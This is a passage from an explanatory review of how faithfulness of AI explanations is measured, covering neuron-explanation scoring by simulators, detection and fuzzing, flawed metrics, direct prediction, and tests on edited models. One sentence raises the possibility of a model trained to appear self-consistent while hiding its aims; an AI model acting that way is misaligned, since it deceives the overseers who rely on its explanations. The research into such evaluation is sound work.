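2. A simulator reads the phrase and other texts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each word.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, with 1 as the maximum.

Here is an invented example with the phrase "fires on words about weather" and two simulators:

| | Rain | and | snow | delayed | trains | Score |
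|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | |
| Simulator A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Simulator B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.45 |

To calculate the correlation, the tester subtracts each row's average from its numbers, multiplies the real and predicted differences word by word, and adds up the products. For simulator A, the total is 80. Dividing this by the square root of 56 × 120, where 56 and 120 are the two rows' sums of squared differences, gives 0.98. Simulator B counts the last two words as weather words because snow delays trains. Its score is less than half as high, although the phrase and the neuron are the same.

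Real scores also depend on the simulator. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activations from phrases. Phrases that a human expert wrote for 100 neurons scored 0.55 on average with this simulator, but 0.34 with a larger Llama model that had only been given instructions. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may learn links between phrases and activations that no person would recognise, and then give higher scores to phrases that people find less informative.

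A phrase can also score high while leaving out something that activates the neuron. Suppose the weather neuron also fires, less strongly, on tennis words. None of the five words in the table is about tennis, so simulator A still scores 0.98. More text wouldn't necessarily help if it were chosen the way Bills and colleagues often chose it. Their "top-and-random" sample combines the texts that activate the neuron most with a few random ones. The top texts would all be about weather, and the random ones might never mention tennis. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that Bills and colleagues used this sample partly to test the method as if each neuron had only one meaning.

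OpenAI reported in its summary of the work that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. It acknowledged that even high-scoring explanations might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

### Treating the phrase as a claim

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested those high-scoring phrases without a simulator. They read each phrase as a claim that the neuron fires on all the texts that fit it and on no others. This is a form of direct prediction, because the claim fixes whether the neuron should be active on any given text. It can be wrong in two ways:

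- A false positive is a text that fits the phrase but doesn't activate the neuron. To look for these, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or expressions that fit the phrase and put each into a sentence.
- A false negative is a text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the phrase. To look for these, the researchers searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted.

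The researchers randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the texts that fitted their phrases (the precision), and the phrases covered 50% of the texts that made the neurons fire (the recall). F1, which combines the two measures, averaged 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a Wednesday music class but not in one about Thursday shopping. Randomly paired phrases and neurons had an F1 of zero, so the explanations did contain information.

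Among these 300 neurons, F1 was almost unrelated to the original score (a correlation of −0.1). This is limited evidence against the score, because every neuron in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation for F1 to correlate with. The error rates are stronger evidence against it, since these were supposed to be the best explanations. However, the test was strict because it counted any activation above zero as firing, while the explanations described what activated the neurons most.

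Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". The original scoring sample had five top texts, which would all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Otherwise, the error goes undetected. Huang and colleagues' own test would detect it, because half of the sentences written to fit the explanation should contain "2001".

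They also tested whether the neurons affect what GPT-2 XL writes. The model can complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers replaced a neuron's activation in that prompt with its activation in "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to "2001". They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, on groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned the concept being tested.

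Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had no more effect than randomly chosen ones, with numbers the only exception. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words had far more effect, so the model did have neurons that mattered, but the explanations were little help in locating them. However, this tests a stronger claim than "fires on numbers", which describes when a neuron is active rather than what its activity does. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

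### Who decides whether a text fits?

Even without a simulator, the method relied on a model to interpret the explanations. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to determine which texts fitted each phrase, then checked the results by hand. They found over 95% of the sentences valid and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

Some explanations don't make clear whether the neuron should fire on a given text. The phrase "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark, and "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. More than 30% of the OpenAI explanations contain the words "related to". The researchers left out texts that could be read either way, which made their error rates more trustworthy, but the rates no longer reflect how often a phrase fails to give a definite prediction.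 In the terms used for self-explanations, the test measured accuracy but not coverage. Huang and colleagues suggest writing such explanations in a programming language instead.

### Asking only which texts activate the unit

Predicting a number for every word is also slow. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed faster tests with yes-or-no answers. In detection scoring, a language model reads the explanation and several passages, then picks out the passages where the feature should be active on at least one word. In fuzzing, the language model reads passages with some words marked and judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

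With Llama 70B as the scorer, detection cost an estimated $588 per 100,000 features, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. For 81 features, people rated how well phrases fitted the texts that activated each feature. Their ratings correlated with scores from fuzzing at 0.69, simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

A language model still has to interpret the phrase, so detection is a simpler task for the simulator, not a form of direct prediction. Detection also has trouble catching phrases that are too broad. EleutherAI, the research group behind these tests, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The phrase "the word stop" is too broad, but randomly chosen passages rarely contain "stop" in any other context, so the test seldom reveals the error.

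Balanced accuracy, the usual score for yes-or-no answers, makes this worse. It averages how often the scorer is right about active texts and how often it is right about inactive ones. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 of a million texts, and its phrase fits those 1,000 and 1,000 inactive ones. Half of the phrase's predictions of activity are wrong. Yet it correctly classifies all the active texts and 99.9% of the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 99.95%.

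Those few false alarms matter to anyone using the phrases to work out what a model is doing. In another EleutherAI experiment, Llama 3.1 8B used phrases to predict which features of Gemma 2 9B were active at the end of a passage. It found 42% of the active features and ruled out about 90% of the inactive ones. But only about 50 of Gemma's 131,000 features are active at a time, so wrongly flagging 10% of the inactive ones would produce about 13,000 false alarms.

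### Checking the metrics themselves

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 metrics for this problem. They started with the correct set of inputs for a unit, such as all the pictures of pets for a neuron that fires on pets. They then removed half at random, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow, or doubled the set with random additions, to imitate one that is too broad. To pass, a metric had to score the altered set lower than the correct one for more than 90% of units in each test.

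Only five metrics passed: F1, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, and two others designed for rare events. Balanced accuracy failed, and so did correlation on top-and-random samples, the form Bills and colleagues had used. It detected the additions for only 60% of real units. The same formula detected them for 99.9% on a random sample of inputs, so the problem was how testers chose the texts. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why OpenAI's top-scoring phrases did badly in Huang's test. They regard their checks as a minimum, so a metric that passes may still be unreliable in other ways.

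Despite these results, both kinds of scoring remain in use. *NeuronScope* (2026) scores phrases for neurons by simulation and correlation, and *DLM-Scope* (2026) scores explanations of features by detection. For vision models, *DUNE* (2026) uses a separate image-text model to estimate how strongly a concept appears in each picture. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a trained simulator to select phrases, then trains other models on them to write explanations, so any quirks in the simulator could affect those explanations.

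### Good scores without reading the phrase

The empty list of class names described earlier outscored real concept explanations. Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found something similar in the data used to score features. Neuronpedia, a public website of feature explanations, stores fuzzing tests in which most of the active passages are cut so that the strongest activation falls on the middle word. Chen tried a rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle word is marked. Its balanced accuracy over 500 features was 0.979, while language models that had read the explanations scored 0.838. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the site's code. A rule that only counted the marks, and so depended less on that reconstruction, still reached 0.969.

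OpenAI's data had a similar flaw. Each neuron's five most activating texts come first in the file. A rule that predicted activity throughout the first five texts and none in the rest scored 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160.

GPT-4 never saw that order, and Chen found no sign that the fuzzing scorers had relied on the middle word. A good score on such data is still not evidence that the scorer used the phrase. Trained simulators are more vulnerable to this problem because they can learn the pattern. When Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages, a version that never saw any explanations scored 83% as high as the version that did.

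A simple control is to give the scorer phrases that belong to other features. On ordinary passages cut at random points, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right phrases and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so most of its score depended on the explanations.

### Do the rankings depend on the scorer?

The level of the scores clearly depends on the simulator. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama 70B for the same phrases, though the two models' detection and fuzzing scores were similar. Rankings have changed less between simulators in the few direct comparisons. Choi and colleagues found that machine-written phrases scored higher than the human expert's under both simulators, by 0.61 to 0.55 and by 0.38 to 0.34. The preference was less stable for individual neurons. The machine's phrase scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons under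 the trained simulator and for 65 under the other.

The choice of test matters too. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that detection and fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores at 0.61, which is low enough that they could often rank phrases differently.

The ranking of features can change even when the scorer stays the same. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) kept Gemini Flash as the scorer and varied other choices, such as which texts they drew from the same collection. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. Across random draws, this share was about 0 for simulation, and for detection it was 0.18 in one target model and 0.07 in the other. The top ten features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would produce. Rewording the phrases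 changed simulation and detection scores much less, but it changed fuzzing scores a great deal, although fuzzing had agreed best with people in the earlier study.

Those are rankings of features, but a tester choosing between two phrases for the same feature needs a finer comparison, and Chen's data suggest that current samples are too small for it. Jev scored 105 phrases for 49 features on both Neuronpedia's passages and the ordinary ones, and the highest-scoring phrase differed between the two sets 29% of the time. But it also differed between two halves of the same set 25% to 31% of the time, so with about ten passages per feature, the choice of passages alone could determine which phrase scored highest.

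## Is direct prediction the more rigorous test?

The argument for direct prediction has three premises:

1. A faithfulness score should depend only on the target model, the explanation and the inputs the tester chooses.
2. A simulator's score also depends on the simulator.
3. Direct prediction removes that dependence.

In 2022, Sia and colleagues moved toward direct prediction with a method that checks explanations without using them to train a separate model. Direct prediction is the more rigorous test if all three premises hold, but each faces a serious objection.

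### Should the reader count?

People want explanations so that they can use them. A loan applicant gains little from an accurate explanation that they can't apply to their own case, so perhaps a score should take the reader into account. Mayne and colleagues' definition does this by requiring a faithful explanation to help someone anticipate the model's answers to similar inputs.

However, testing what a reader can do with an explanation measures its usefulness, and an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's invented heat maps helped users even though every map was wrong. A list of forty exact weights could also be faithful without helping someone at a bank counter. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* therefore treats simulatability as a measure of usefulness and leaves open whether the explanations are faithful.

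In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) measured faithfulness and simulatability separately. They compared feature attributions that marked single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. To test faithfulness, they removed the marked words to see whether the target model's answer changed, and kept only those words to see whether it stayed the same. To test simulatability, they trained a second model to predict the target's answers with and without the explanations.

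Pairs of phrases helped the simulator most in nine of 12 comparisons. They never ranked first when the researchers removed the marked words, but they ranked first in seven comparisons when the researchers kept only those words, so they were not simply useful but unfaithful. A single score would not have shown that their ranking depended on the test.

A harder objection is that an explanation yields no predictions until a reader interprets it. To apply "All birds can fly" to penguins, a reader has to know that penguins are birds. The premise therefore has to allow for a reader who knows the language and some basic facts, though it can still exclude the reader's guesses about how the target model usually behaves. Chen and colleagues tried to set this limit by telling simulators to predict only what an explanation logically entails, but a simulator may not follow that instruction.

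### Do baselines and pools correct for the simulator?

Defenders of simulators can reply that testers already correct for the simulator's influence. They subtract the score a simulator gets without the explanation, and they average the results of several simulators.

In this invented example, the loan model's explanation is a rule. Two simulators predict the model's decisions on the same applications, and the tester also applies the rule directly.

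| | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 60 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Simulator B | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Rule applied directly | | 80 | |

Simulator A gains 20 of a possible 40 points, so its NSG is 0.50. Simulator B gains nothing. The explanation, the target model and the applications are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the simulators. The two scores differ even after the baseline is subtracted, because a simulator that already predicts the model well has less to learn from the rule.

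The score can penalise a simulator for following the explanation. If B applied the rule every time instead of making its own predictions, its accuracy would fall from 85% to 80%. Its NSG would then be −0.05 / 0.15 = −0.33, even though the rule matches the model on 80% of applications.

Even if only the ranking of explanations matters, the choice of simulator can change it. The five simulators in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues ranked the target models fairly consistently, but nothing guarantees this. Suppose a second explanation gives a rule that matches the loan model on 78% of applications, including some unusual ones that B gets wrong. A applies the rule to everything and reaches 78%, for an NSG of 0.45. B uses it only for the unusual applications and reaches 91%, for an NSG of 0.40. A therefore ranks the first explanation higher, while B ranks the second higher. The second is more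 informative for a reader who already knows what B knows, but that concerns only its usefulness to that reader.

Averaging across simulators doesn't remove the dependence either, because someone still has to choose which simulators to include. For the first explanation, the average accuracy of A and B rises from 72.5% to 82.5%, which gives an NSG of 0.36. If the tester adds another simulator exactly like B, the NSG falls to 0.29.

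Pooling simulators reduces errors that only one simulator makes, but it can't cancel errors they all make. All five simulators used by Mayne and colleagues predicted too many changed answers when given no explanation. In the 2026 study by Poché and colleagues, three of the four simulators agreed on about 85% of their predictions, perhaps partly because these three tended to solve the task themselves. The researchers recommend using stronger simulators.

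Mayne and colleagues also say that stronger simulators give a tighter bound on faithfulness. A weak reader may miss information in an explanation, so the best reader's accuracy is closer to the accuracy the explanation makes possible. But a strong simulator may not need the explanation. In the invented example, B is the more accurate simulator, but it scored 85% both with and without the rule, so we can't learn anything about the rule from its accuracy.

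Reading difficulty could also affect scores. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' explanations to users had a higher NSG than their chains of thought. The chains averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations. The researchers suggest that simulators may have had more trouble finding the relevant reasons in the longer text.

A tester could instead choose one simulator, publish it and use it for every comparison. That would make the scores repeatable, but an NSG of 0.50 from simulator A would still partly reflect A's low accuracy without the explanations.

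### What remains when the simulator is gone

Direct prediction removes the simulator's guess, but the score still depends on how the tester words the question, extracts the claim and chooses the inputs. For example, deleting one sentence from a prompt tripled how often models predicted a different answer on the film task. The target model can also seem to break a rule that it followed if it misperceives the input.

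Simulator tests involve similar choices, though wording may matter less in some of them. When Mayne and colleagues tried three descriptions of the target model's role, such as a diagnosis assistant or a cardiologist, Qwen3-32B's NSG stayed between 26.3% and 29.9%.

The choices in a direct test are easier to check than a simulator's judgement. A tester can publish the question, the extraction method and the calculation, and a critic can change one of them and run the test again. But if a simulator predicts "approve" for an applicant whose ratio is below the stated threshold, the critic can't easily tell whether it misread the rule or deliberately set it aside. Asking the simulator for its reasons would only produce another untested explanation.

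A larger limitation is that direct prediction works only for explicit claims. If an explanation is vague, the tester could ask the model for a threshold, but would then be testing the new answer rather than the original explanation. The model may also have no fixed threshold. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave figures from 30% to 75% for the same partly red apple.

This requirement also favours models whose decisions fit a short rule. Suppose a loan model weighs dozens of factors in ways that vary from case to case, and reports this. Its explanation would get no credit in a direct test, even though it might be faithful. A forecast doesn't need a rule, but it contains no reasons, so a correct forecast doesn't show that the model can explain its answer.

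Adding an interpreter to handle prose makes the score depend on the reader again. In the test with edited pictures, for example, changing the interpreter lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score.

Direct prediction is the more rigorous test when the explanation alone determines the answer. For most prose explanations, evaluators in practice choose between a simulator and an interpreter, and either can affect the score.

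### A direct score needs a baseline too

A rule that correctly predicts 80% of a model's answers can add little if the model usually gives the same answer. Suppose the loan model approves 75 of 100 applicants. Always predicting "approve" would be right 75 times, so by the same formula as NSG, the rule achieves (0.80 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.20 of the possible improvement. If the model approved only half of the applicants, the same 80% would be 0.60 of the possible improvement.

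This baseline comes from the target model's answers, so it doesn't depend on a simulator's knowledge. The tester still has to choose a sensible baseline, such as repeating the current answer for a forecast or weighting every attribute equally for a choice between two drugs.

The total can also hide which answers the rule predicts well. Suppose it correctly predicts 70 of the 75 approvals and 10 of the 25 rejections, for an overall accuracy of 80%. Compared with always predicting "approve", it gains 10 correct rejections and loses 5 correct approvals. For someone investigating why the model rejects people, the 10 out of 25 is more relevant than the 80%.

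Coverage also matters. A tester could compare a narrow rule, such as "I reject applicants who have no income", with a broader one by using each rule's prediction where it makes one and predicting "approve" for all other applicants. The table shows the result for the same 100 applicants, assuming that the model rejects all five who have no income.

| Explanation | Applicants covered | Correct where it applies | Correct elsewhere | Total correct |
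|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 75 of 100 | 75 |
| No-income rule | 5 | 5 of 5 | 75 of 95 | 80 |
| Threshold rule | 100 | 80 of 100 | | 80 |

The two rules get the same score, although the narrow rule is always right where it applies and the other is wrong for one applicant in five. An applicant with no income can rely on the narrow rule, but an applicant with an ordinary salary learns nothing from it.

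### Does either test reach the model's reasoning?

One objection applies to both simulators and direct prediction. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that tests which only compare a model's outputs measure self-consistency, meaning whether its explanations and answers agree. They regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree, or it could be trained to appear consistent while hiding its aims.

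Suppose a loan model follows its stated threshold except that it rejects everyone from one small village. If no test application comes from that village, the explanation passes. More varied inputs could reveal the exception, but they wouldn't help with a model that compares each applicant with memorised cases and always reaches the decision the threshold would give. Its explanation would predict every answer correctly and still describe the wrong process.

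Jacovi and Goldberg identified an assumption that would close this gap: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They described it as an assumption that existing tests rely on, and left it to later work to determine whether it is true. The assumption is much more plausible for models that agree on every possible input than for models that agree on a hundred inputs.

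To support their objection, Parcalabescu and Frank ran existing faithfulness tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For Llama 2 7B on one dataset, the share of explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test.

GPT-2's results on that dataset show how this can happen. The older model tended to give the same answer however the researchers changed its input or reasoning. So it scored 100% on two tests where a stable answer counts as a sign of faithfulness (adding a misleading hint and paraphrasing the reasoning), and 0% on three where a changed answer does (cutting the reasoning short, adding a mistake to it and replacing it with dots).

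The two researchers also proposed a measure called CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. If a loan model's decision depends mainly on the postcode while the wording of its explanation depends mainly on income, the score will be low. CC-SHAP comes closer to the model's internal workings, but the researchers still classify it as a measure of self-consistency.

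Some evidence links output tests to what happens inside a model. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models to score better on one faithfulness measure and checked whether other scores improved. For their internal measure, they made a model unlearn the knowledge behind a step in its reasoning, then checked whether its answer changed. Training on tests that alter the written reasoning improved this internal score in 40 of 48 settings.

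The improvements were small. On one dataset, the best of these tests raised the internal score by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on one of the tests that alter the reasoning improved the score on another in only 96 of 144 cases, so these tests are imperfect substitutes for one another. The internal measure also misses any knowledge that the written reasoning doesn't mention.

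None of these comparisons included NSG or a stated threshold, but the objection applies to both. A successful direct prediction shows that a rule fits the model's behaviour on the chosen inputs, but not that the model used that rule. Researchers can investigate that only by looking inside the model, as Atkinson and colleagues did with reported weights.

### Grading the tests on edited models

Faithfulness tests can also be compared on cases where the faithful explanation is known. *SIFT* (2026) points out that such cases have to be constructed or audited by experts because nobody can observe faithfulness directly. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) constructed them by editing information stored in the models.

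One version of a model was made to treat Rihanna as a researcher, and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" to the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. A good faithfulness metric should score the faithful explanation in each pair higher than the unfaithful one. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does so, and choosing at random would give 0.5.

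The researchers tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and multi-step reasoning. In the main experiment, they edited the models by adding new facts to the prompt and used prepared explanations that matched the edits. The table shows the lowest and highest diagnosticity across the models and tasks.

| Metric | What counts as a sign of faithfulness | Diagnosticity |
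|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | The explanation helps a simulator predict the answer | 0.005–0.077 |
| Counterfactual edits | The explanation mentions an added word that changed the answer | 0.000 |
| Early answering | Cutting the reasoning short affects the answer | 0.286–0.752 |
| Filler tokens | Replacing the reasoning with dots affects the answer | 0.266–0.824 |
| Adding mistakes | Putting an error in the reasoning affects the answer | 0.405–0.599 |
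| Paraphrasing | Rewording the reasoning has little effect on the answer | 0.509–0.609 |
| CC-SHAP | The same input words drive the answer and the explanation | 0.318–0.939 |

No metric was reliably better than chance. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight combinations of model and task. Simulatability gave the faithful explanation the higher score in fewer than 8% of pairs. It did no better when the researchers edited Qwen's parameters instead of its prompt, or when they used a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

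Simulatability scored far below chance, probably mostly because the formula counts ties as failures. The simulator, Llama 3.2 3B, had to predict the answer to the original question, and both explanations in a pair support that answer. "Rihanna is a researcher" and "Rihanna is a lawyer" both suggest "no", so they will usually receive the same score. Suppose a metric scores the faithful explanation higher in 13 of 1,000 pairs, the unfaithful one higher in another 13, and the two equally in the rest. Its diagnosticity would be 0.013, even though it isn't biased towards unfaithful explanations. Counting each tie as half a success would give 0.5.

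Zaman and Srivastava found a similar effect in other metrics. The filler-token test had a diagnosticity of 0.008 on the fact-checking task when it recorded only whether Qwen's answer changed. Recording how much Qwen's confidence in its answer changed, which makes ties rare, raised this to 0.824. They didn't try a graded version of simulatability.

The labels also depend on whether the edits worked. To check this, the researchers measured how often the edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It did so for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogies. CC-SHAP's highest and lowest scores both came from the analogy task, so neither is reliable evidence about the metric. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the broader point that labels of this kind hold only for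 a particular task and type of edit.

The same design could allow a fairer comparison if the tester asked a new question. For example, the tester could ask the model that treats Rihanna as a researcher, "Is Rihanna a lawyer?" The faithful explanation would now imply "no" and the unfaithful one "yes". Both a simulator and direct prediction could tell them apart, and the tester could count how often each method did so. The 2025 study didn't include either test on new questions, so its results can't show which method is better at recognising a faithful explanation.
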